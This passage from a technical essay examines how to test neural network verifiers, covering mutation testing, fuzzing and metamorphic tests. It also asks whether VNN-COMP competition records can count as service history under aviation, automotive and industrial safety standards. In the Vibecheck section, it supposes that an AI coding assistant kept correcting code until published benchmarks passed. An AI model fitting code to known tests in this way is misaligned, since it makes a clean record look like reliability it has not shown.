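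The pooling error in auto_LiRPA was easier to expose because it made the bounds far too narrow, which let the verifier complete false proofs. A suite's sensitivity therefore depends on the kind of fault and the strength of the verifier's bounds, as well as on the test cases.

### Mutation testing

Zhou and colleagues' experiment is a small example of mutation testing, a standard way to evaluate test suites. The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change in its code, and runs the suite on every copy. The suite "kills" a copy, or mutant, if at least one test gives a wrong result. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, not counting those whose change does no harm.

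In the earlier pooling cases, for example, the verifier has to compute an upper bound on the sum of the layer's outputs, and it returns unsat if this bound is below the threshold c. The table shows what five mutants would do with the attack switched off.

| Change in the code | Effect on the pooling cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| uses the kernel size as the stride | computes 0.5 instead of 1 for k = 2, s = 1, and gives a false proof for c = 0.75 | killed |
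| divides by k + 1 instead of k | computes 0.67 instead of 1 for k = 2, s = 1, and gives a false proof for c = 0.75 | killed |
| skips the last window | computes 0 instead of 0.5 for k = 2, s = 2, and gives a false proof for c = 0.25 | killed |
| makes every upper bound 10% too small | gives no false proof | survives |
| makes every upper bound 10% too large | still proves every unsat case | harmless here |

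The suite kills three of the four harmful mutants. The fourth survives because the sat cases miss small underestimates. If the true maximum is M, a sat case with threshold c reveals an underestimate only if the bound is too small by a fraction greater than 1 − c/M. Even the most sensitive pooling case detects only underestimates of more than 25%. Adding a sat case with c = 0.95 for k = 2 and s = 1 would kill the surviving mutant, because its bound there is 0.9. With c = 0.999, the suite would detect an error of 0.2%, and the margin would still be far larger than any rounding error in a network this small.

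Small cases with exact bounds can detect much smaller faults than SoundnessBench's trained networks can, because loose bounds on those networks make small faults harder to detect. But the small cases miss faults that appear only in deep networks or after many splits, so a suite needs both.

A mutation score depends on the choice of mutants. Tiny typing errors are easy to generate but may not resemble developers' mistakes, so it helps to include real past faults, such as the stride error and the faulty "or". The size of the faults also matters. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) defines a cost for how far an unsound bounding rule is from being sound, based on counterexamples from ProveSound, Singh and colleagues' program for checking such rules. The cost is meant to guide an automatic search for new rules, but a tester could also use it to sort mutants by size and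 report the smallest ones that the suite reliably kills.

### Fuzzing and metamorphic tests

A fixed suite covers only the configurations its author thought of. Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, generated new ones automatically, in what they believed was the first work of its kind for neural network verifiers. Their program makes random changes to the network, such as adding noise to its weights or swapping two neurons, and to the constants in the property. It then gives the result to several verifiers and looks for disagreements and crashes. (They also call these changes mutations, but here they affect the test case and leave the verifier alone.)

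Xie and Zhang started from one digit classifier with three hidden layers of 50 neurons. They reported two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of the ERAN bugs and fixed one, while the Marabou and Neurify bugs remained unconfirmed. Xie and Zhang do not say how many of the five bugs led to false proofs.

Their program treats the verifier whose answer differs from all the others as the faulty one, so it would pick out the only correct verifier if the others shared a fault. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) instead settles disagreements by checking the counterexample, as the competition does. Its method of shrinking the network also helps count distinct faults, since failures that shrink to the same small network probably have the same cause.

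Metamorphic tests, such as the earlier comparison of an instance with its ReluSplitter version, need only one verifier. Several other changes to an instance have a predictable effect on the correct verdict.

| Change to the instance | What must follow |
|---|---|
| make the region smaller | if the property held before, it still holds |
| cut the region into two parts | the property holds on the whole region exactly if it holds on both parts |
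| double a ReLU's incoming weights and bias, and halve its outgoing weights | the verdict stays the same |
| replace average pooling with a convolution that computes the same averages | the verdict stays the same |

The last change could have exposed the stride error without any known answer. The two layers compute the same linear function, so their interval bounds should agree except for rounding, but the faulty pooling bounds would not have matched those of the other layer.

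A tester can also apply such changes to an instance with a planted counterexample. This produces many new violated instances whose answers are easy to confirm by running the network, but they should not all count towards n because they come from the same original.

ACT checks its bounds against sampled values separately for every neuron, as Kaijie Liu and Yulei Sui described in a 2026 conference paper. But the samples have to come close to the extremes to reveal a faulty bound. Suppose a neuron adds up 25 inputs between 0 and 1, and the verifier's upper bound is 22.5 instead of 25. Random inputs add up to 12.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so random sampling will practically never exceed the faulty bound. Setting every input to 1 will exceed it. In deeper layers, where the extreme is harder to calculate, the tester could use an attack to push each neuron's value as high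 as possible.

### Can a clean result count as evidence?

Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This objection is especially strong for a verifier, because its developers claim that it is sound for every network within its scope, and no finite number of tests can establish that. People also use verifiers because they do not want to rely on samples, but if they trust a verifier only because it passed sample tests, they are still relying on samples.

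Someone who takes this view would rather prove the verifier correct. ProveSound can prove bounding rules correct for networks with any weights, but only up to a chosen number of neurons in the previous layer and a chosen number of symbolic variables. The project would still need to test the verifier's code, which ProveSound does not check.

The opposing view is that a project doesn't need to know that a verifier is sound for every network. It needs grounds to trust one version, with fixed settings, on a short list of layers, and for this purpose a measured detection rate is useful. Suppose engineers believe there is a 20% chance that the verifier has a harmful fault within this scope, and the suite kills 90% of realistic mutants. If the verifier passes, the chance that it has a fault falls to

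0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the suite kills only half of the mutants, a verifier that passes still has an 11% chance of being faulty. The initial 20% is a judgement, and the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the mutants resemble real faults. The calculation also requires new test cases if the developers have used the existing ones to repair the verifier.

Within this limited scope, the second view is more convincing because the engineers can state their assumptions and others can challenge them. The verifier that could throw away a third of its subproblems shows that a clean result is much weaker evidence without a measured detection rate. Even 2.4% is too high if an unsat verdict is the only evidence against a dangerous failure. The project would then also need a proof that a separate program can check, or a second verifier that shares no code with the first.

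## Whether a competition record can count as service history

A project team may want to cite a verifier's past use as evidence alongside the team's own test results, and the published results of VNN-COMP are an obvious record to cite. Safety standards allow past use as evidence about software, but only under conditions written for ordinary products.

### What the standards require of past use

In DO-178C, the aviation software standard, product service history means an unbroken period in which the software operates in a known environment while somebody records its failures. An applicant can offer this history in place of some of the normal evidence if the history demonstrates equivalent safety and the certification authority agrees. The applicant has to show that the earlier use resembles the planned use and lasted long enough, and that configuration management and problem reporting were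 good enough to trust the record. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Software Service History Handbook* (2002), written for the previous edition of the standard, breaks this down into questions about problem reporting, operation, environment and time. DO-330 has a similar provision for tools, so a project could offer a verifier's history.

ISO 26262 uses the term "increased confidence from use". Clause 11.4.7 in part 8 sets four conditions:

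- People have already used the tool for the same purpose, in comparable use cases and a comparable environment.
- The data about this use are sufficient and adequate.
- The tool's specification has not changed.
- Somebody has collected the tool's malfunctions systematically.

The project then has to analyse the tool's version and configuration, the period of use, the circumstances of each malfunction, and the malfunctions the developers fixed in earlier versions. The argument is valid only for the version analysed.

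ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most demanding, and the weight given to increased confidence from use depends on that grade. At TCL3, where a verifier without other safeguards would normally fall, the standard highly recommends this method for ASIL A and B. For ASIL C and D it only recommends the method, and highly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard.

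The "proven in use" provision of IEC 61508 applies to parts of the safety system itself, such as a sensor or a piece of embedded software. For offline tools, clause 7.4.4.6 of part 3 allows evidence that combines tool validation with a history of successful use in similar environments and for similar applications. This evidence is required only for class T3 tools. A verifier is in class T2, so a project would provide the verifier's history voluntarily.

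Part 7 of IEC 61508 adds numerical criteria in an annex on existing software. Handling 3,000 demands without a failure supports, with 95% confidence, a failure probability below one in a thousand per demand. That is the limit for safety integrity level 3 in systems that rarely have to act, and level 4 requires 30,000 demands. The demands must be independent and distributed as they will be in later operation, and a mechanism must detect any failure. The annex is not about tools, but its conditions apply to any argument of this kind.

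### The argument for a clean record

To use a verifier's clean competition record, a project would have to defend five premises:

1. The program that ran in the competition is the one the project will use.
2. The competition instances resemble the project's own.
3. The verifier handled enough of them.
4. If it had given a wrong verdict, somebody would have noticed and recorded it.
5. The developers kept the version stable and kept track of its faults.

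If all five were true, the lack of recorded errors would be good evidence that the verifier rarely gives a false proof in the project's own work.

### Which program ran

Ladner and colleagues give a commit, the identifier of one exact state of a program's source code, for every 2026 entry except the winner, α,β-CROWN, out of thirteen. The α,β-CROWN entry has a separate repository, with a note that this version is only for reproducing the competition results and that people should otherwise use the main version. An engineer who follows this advice will install a program closely related to the one that won, but without its competition record. Agate, Bright, CORA and nnenum also link to repositories named after the 2026 edition.

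The engineer could ignore the advice and install the competition version. The record would then apply, but the project would miss every later correction, including fixes for soundness faults. Other software with a service history has the same problem, and the usual solution is to analyse each change and argue that the history still applies. This is manageable if a supplier makes a few small changes a year, but much harder for a research verifier whose developers add new methods between editions of the competition.

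A commit also doesn't identify the whole program. Most verifiers depend on other software, such as PyTorch, a graphics driver or the solver Gurobi, and each team supplies a script that installs what its tool needs. If the script installs the newest release of a library, the same commit can produce a different program a year later. For instance, the average-pooling error was in the library auto_LiRPA, so whether a tool built on it contains the error depends on which version the script installs.

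A tool's settings matter as much as its code. According to Brix and colleagues, many of the most successful tools switch between several verification strategies, each with its own parameters. The rules let teams tune their tools for each benchmark, and in practice teams could also tune them for each network. Teams used this freedom to different degrees in 2026. NNV's developers chose a solver approach for each benchmark, while Agate's only such adjustment was to process fewer items at once on large models. NeuralSAT's team says its tool runs without any tuning.

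A tool with separate settings for each of the 24 regular-track benchmarks has 24 short records instead of one long one. Half of these benchmarks have 72 instances or fewer. A project with a new network will probably need settings that were not used in the competition, and even the tool's default settings may not have been used there.

### How the competition differs from a project

A few of the competition's problems resemble ones that might arise in a certification project. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment supplier, proposed the benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts to give verifier developers a realistic case from future avionics. It contains three convolutional networks that take a series of sensor measurements as input. The properties to be verified limit how much the estimate of remaining life may change when some inputs change, require it to move in the right direction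 as a part wears, or keep it within an expected range. A company with a similar network could argue that this is comparable use, but the service history would consist of 62 instances.

Many other benchmarks are simplified versions of real applications. Their authors changed the networks to suit current verifiers:

- The object detector has a much smaller core than YOLOv2, the network on which it is based.
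- The vision transformers have few layers, and their authors replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation.
- For database indexes, the original design selects one of several networks at each step. The benchmark's authors trained a single larger network instead, because verifiers did not support the selection step.

These changes are reasonable for a research competition, but they remove unusual operations that could expose errors in a verifier.

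Benchmark selection has a similar effect. Tool participants choose the benchmarks by vote, according to the VNN-COMP website, and they have little reason to vote for one their tools cannot read. In 2026, every benchmark outside the regular track received at least one vote and entered the extended track, but only six tools have a score there.

The time limits are also short by the standards of a certification project. SafeNLP allows 20 seconds per instance, and ACAS Xu allows 116 seconds, although some of its instances originally took days. VGGNet16, a large image classifier, gets an average of 20 minutes. An engineer checking one important property might let a verifier run for a week. By then it could have created millions of subproblems, filled the memory and started writing to disk, and could fail in ways that never occur in a two-minute run.

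The hardware is the easiest part to match. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the same type of rented Amazon machine, with an A10G graphics processor, 32 virtual processors and 128 GB of memory. A project can rent the same type, so it doesn't have to argue that its own workstation is similar enough.

Developers also have time to prepare for the competition's instances. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which left developers 53 days to adapt their tools. Benchmark proposers have to supply a program that generates instances from a random seed, so the final images may be new, but developers already know the networks and the type of property. In a project, by contrast, a verifier has to handle a network that its developers have never seen.

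### How much use the competition provides

The 2026 edition had 3,618 instances, which one machine could run in 147.5 hours, or just over six days, even if every run timed out. The number of instances is of the same order of magnitude as the 3,000 demands in the annex of IEC 61508, which might suggest that a verifier with a clean record has reached level 3.

However, only violated instances count here. Even if the 1,182 that α,β-CROWN found in the regular track were all independent, they would fall short of 3,000. Only about 175 of them were hard enough to test another verifier's bounds, because SuperSimple found the rest with an ordinary attack.

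The final evaluation also runs each tool only once on each instance, so it doesn't show whether a verifier would return the same verdict on a second run. DO-330 requires the user to address that question.

Combining several years of results adds less evidence than it seems to, because many benchmarks are reused. Fifteen of the 24 regular-track benchmarks have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names, and they supply 2,576 of the 3,373 instances. In some of them, a new seed selects new images for the same networks. In ACAS Xu, even the properties are fixed, so a verifier entered for five years is tested on the same 186 instances five times. Repeated tests can reveal an error that a developer has recently introduced, but they add little evidence about how the verifier performs on other networks.

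### Whether anyone would have noticed an error

The IEC annex requires a mechanism that detects any failure. The competition does not meet this condition, because it detects a false proof only when another tool refutes it.

Ordinary use is even worse at revealing false proofs. Suppose a company uses a verifier for ten years and it gives a false proof in the third year. The engineers see the verdict they hoped for and move on. They will learn of the error only if the network later misbehaves at an input the proof covered and somebody traces the fault back to the proof. Years of use can reveal crashes, misread files and invalid counterexamples, because users notice these, but very few false proofs.

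A simple calculation shows how much detection matters. Let N be the number of violated instances that a verifier's attack misses, p the probability of a false proof on each, and d the probability that somebody notices a false proof. The expected number of recorded errors is Npd. If there are none, the 95% upper bound on p is about

p ≈ 3 / (Nd),

provided that the instances are independent. The 175 difficult violations in the competition have known counterexamples, so d is 1 and the bound is 1.7%. Now suppose a company has verified 5,000 such properties over many years, and the chance that anyone would notice a false proof is 1%. The bound is then about 6%. The competition record would be the stronger evidence, although the company used the verifier on almost thirty times as many violated properties.

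Both figures are optimistic, because instances on the same network tend to fail together, and a strong attack leaves fewer than 175 instances to test a verifier's bounds. But a service history in the usual sense would not be better evidence than the competition about the most important error, which is reporting that a property holds when it doesn't. A standard that requires years of use relies on users noticing when a product fails, and to a verifier's users this error looks like a successful result.

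### Versions and problem reports

The competition's organisers keep better records than many commercial users do. They publish each tool's result files and the scripts that compute the scores. Since 2022, the submission system has also logged the output of every installation and run for the team to follow.

Competition records begin late in a tool's development, though. The system introduced in 2022 let teams run as many tests as they needed on the official machines before the final evaluation. In 2026 the organisers also published the evaluation platform, so a team can now imitate an official run on its own server. If a team finds a false proof in June and fixes its cause, the July results won't show the error. Under ISO 26262, the false proof would count as a malfunction of an earlier version, and the project would have to analyse it.

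Nobody maintains a common list of soundness faults in neural network verifiers. A project would have to look for Marabou's faults in a footnote to a competition report and for auto_LiRPA's in the SoundnessBench paper by Zhou and colleagues. Users of the verifier with the faulty "or" cannot tell from the paper by Troxell and colleagues that the fault is in their tool.

Agate's description comes closest to a proper problem report. It gives the cause and effect of the bug, and states that the developer has fixed it and that the tool's tests are now much better at detecting such errors. A project would still need the commit that contains the correction and the cause of the false alarms that this bug doesn't explain.

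NeuralSAT's code stayed the same between the 2025 and 2026 editions, but the organisers changed their check for counterexamples. Even when a program's code is unchanged, its results are comparable over time only if the definition of failure also stays the same.

### Vibecheck: a clean record without a history

Vibecheck is a useful test of the argument because it has one of the best records in the competition but is very new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak spent only two months on it with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what to build instead of writing the code by hand. It came second in both tracks in 2026. In the regular track it settled 3,108 of 3,373 instances, or 92%, without a penalty. In the extended track it scored 574 out of a possible 600.

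This result is informative because a carelessly written program would probably not have achieved it. Vibecheck read networks and properties from all the benchmarks and produced 1,161 counterexamples that passed the organisers' check. It returned unsat 1,947 times, and no other tool found a valid counterexample to any of these verdicts. It also avoided penalties on SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench.

Older tools did not necessarily receive fewer penalties. The same laboratory's nnenum, which Bak presented in 2021, received 58, while α,β-CROWN received one after years of development. A defender of Vibecheck could reasonably ask why a project should prefer an older tool with more recorded errors.

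One answer is that Vibecheck's developers could have used much of the competition's test material while writing the program. Most of the benchmarks were several years old, and the organisers had published the verdicts and counterexamples of earlier entrants. A developer can give this material to a coding assistant, run the program, and have the assistant correct the code wherever its results disagree with the published ones. This is a sensible way to develop a verifier, and it removes real faults. But if Wehbe and Bak worked like this, the clean record partly shows that the assistant kept correcting the code until these benchmarks passed. The competition report does not describe how they tested Vibecheck, but refers readers to Bak's blog post, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (2026), for the development process.

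Use over time would provide evidence that a single competition cannot. Other people would run Vibecheck on networks its developers had never considered, such as ones with unusual layers, and with damaged files or too little memory. Their fault reports would show how quickly the developers respond and whether one correction causes another error. Continued use would also show whether anyone understands the code well enough to maintain it. That is an open question for any program that an AI system has largely written, and for a research tool whose main author has graduated. These questions are part of the reason that stability and maturity matter under DO-178C.

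A longer service history would add much less evidence about false proofs, because users rarely notice them. Five years of satisfied users would not show that Vibecheck's bounds are sound for attention layers, but a few hundred new violated instances with hidden counterexamples could reveal a serious fault in an afternoon. A project considering Vibecheck should therefore run such tests instead of waiting for a longer history. The same applies to α,β-CROWN, even though its record goes back to 2021.

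Vibecheck also shows that a high rank no longer implies years of development. A team that entered a strong verifier in 2021 had usually worked on it for years and corrected many faults. If an assistant can now produce a competitive verifier in two months, a project can't infer from a tool's performance that the tool has had years of correction.

### What the record can support

A competition record has advantages over a supplier's own account of satisfied customers. The organisers run the tools, so a team cannot quietly leave out a bad result, and the penalties give rivals a reason to look for wrong verdicts. Outsiders can also repeat the evaluation. Most of the machines cost about three dollars an hour in 2022, according to Brix and colleagues. At that rate, a complete run of one tool in 2026 would cost less than 450 dollars even if every instance timed out.

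Some organisers have ties to the competitors. Taylor Johnson and Stanley Bak, the general chairs in 2026, each belong to the teams behind two entrants, and several other organisers work on verifiers or for the institutions that develop them. The public data make it hard for anyone to manipulate results unnoticed, but a safety assessor might still ask someone without a tool in the competition to repeat the runs that a project wants to cite.

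The record is much more reliable when it shows an error than when it shows none. A confirmed false proof is a fact about a particular version, whatever the benchmark looks like, and a project has to take it into account. The lack of confirmed false proofs supports only a weak conclusion. Under the existing standards, this leaves the record with the following uses:

| Standard and situation | How a project could use the competition record |
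|---|---|
| IEC 61508, class T2 | supporting evidence when it assesses how far to rely on the verifier |
| ISO 26262, another activity would very probably catch a false proof (TCL1) | a reason to choose this verifier, since the standard requires no qualification |
| ISO 26262, TCL2 or TCL3 | a source of known malfunctions and test cases, but not "increased confidence from use" |
| DO-330, TQL-5 | part of the list of known problems that the user has to analyse |
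| DO-330, TQL-4 | the same, but no substitute for a description and verification of the tool's functions |

The competition record could thus count as some evidence where a false proof would do little harm or where another activity would expose it. It can't, under any of these standards, justify relying on an unsat verdict as the only evidence against a dangerous failure. At ISO 26262's higher tool confidence levels, a typical entry fails the conditions in clause 11.4.7 that require a comparable use and a systematic collection of malfunctions, and adding more benchmarks would not change that.

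A project can still rerun competition instances itself, with the verifier version, settings and machine it plans to use. The instances with known answers then become ordinary validation tests, and the project no longer has to argue that someone else's use was similar to its own.

### How to build a usable record

The organisers could make the most progress by keeping each tool as it was in the final evaluation and running it on new benchmarks a year later. This would measure how reliable a given version is on problems that its developers did not prepare for. Brix and colleagues, and later Ladner and colleagues, have instead proposed keeping some benchmarks fixed to measure the field's progress from year to year. At the 2022 price, running all thirteen tools on a set as large as the 2026 one would cost at most about 5,800 dollars.

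To do this, the organisers would need to store more than a commit. The new evaluation platform already runs tools in Docker containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, so archiving the container would preserve those libraries. The organisers would also have to record the graphics driver and the processor type, which a container does not control.

Second, the organisers could hold back new instances with planted counterexamples until the teams have submitted their final versions, then publish the instances with the results. They would need about 300 independent instances, several times as many as SoundnessBench had in 2026, to bring the upper bound on a verifier's error rate down to 1%. A verifier that cannot read the secret networks should receive no credit, so that the organisers can include unusual layers.

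The organisers could add a separate ranking for tools that use one fixed configuration across all benchmarks. Each tool's results would then form a single record, and a project could adopt the same settings unchanged. The leading tools would solve fewer instances this way, so the organisers could also keep the tuned ranking for teams that want to show their best performance.

Each published result should also include how the tool reached its verdict. It could state whether an attack, the first bounds or splitting settled the instance, and whether the method was sound or probabilistic. For a penalty, it should give the original verdict and the reason for rejecting it. The organisers already have part of this information in the result files and logs, so they would mainly have to agree on a format.

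The record could improve after the competition ends, because better attacks may refute an unsat verdict from 2026. Each year the organisers could run the newest attacks on all earlier unsat verdicts, starting with those that only one tool reached, such as ACT's proofs on the vision transformers. If an attack found a valid counterexample, they would add the false proof to a public register of faults, with the affected versions, the layer or option that triggers the error, and the commit that corrects it. Developers and independent researchers could report other faults to the same register. If ten years of new attacks failed to refute a verdict, that would not prove it correct, but it would deserve more confidence than one that nobody had examined since the competition.

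A project may not need a verifier's history if the verifier can write proofs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a checker for such proofs in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* and prove that it is sound. A project could run this checker on every unsat verdict it wants to use, and the checker would reject an invalid proof regardless of the verifier's past results. If VNN-COMP stored such proofs, later users could recheck old verdicts with better checkers.

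Until the competition offers something like this, a project can build its own history. It would fix one version of a verifier, run it on each new version of its networks, and compare every verdict with that of a second tool that shares no code with the first. During a trial period, the engineers would not rely on the proofs and would continue all their ordinary tests. They would record every disagreement, crash and correction, and occasionally add new planted counterexamples to check that they would notice a false proof. Because the project would use its own networks, settings and machines, it would not have to argue that they are comparable to the competition's. Even so, checking 500 properties every week for a year would produce 26,000 verdicts, but most would concern nearly the same network.
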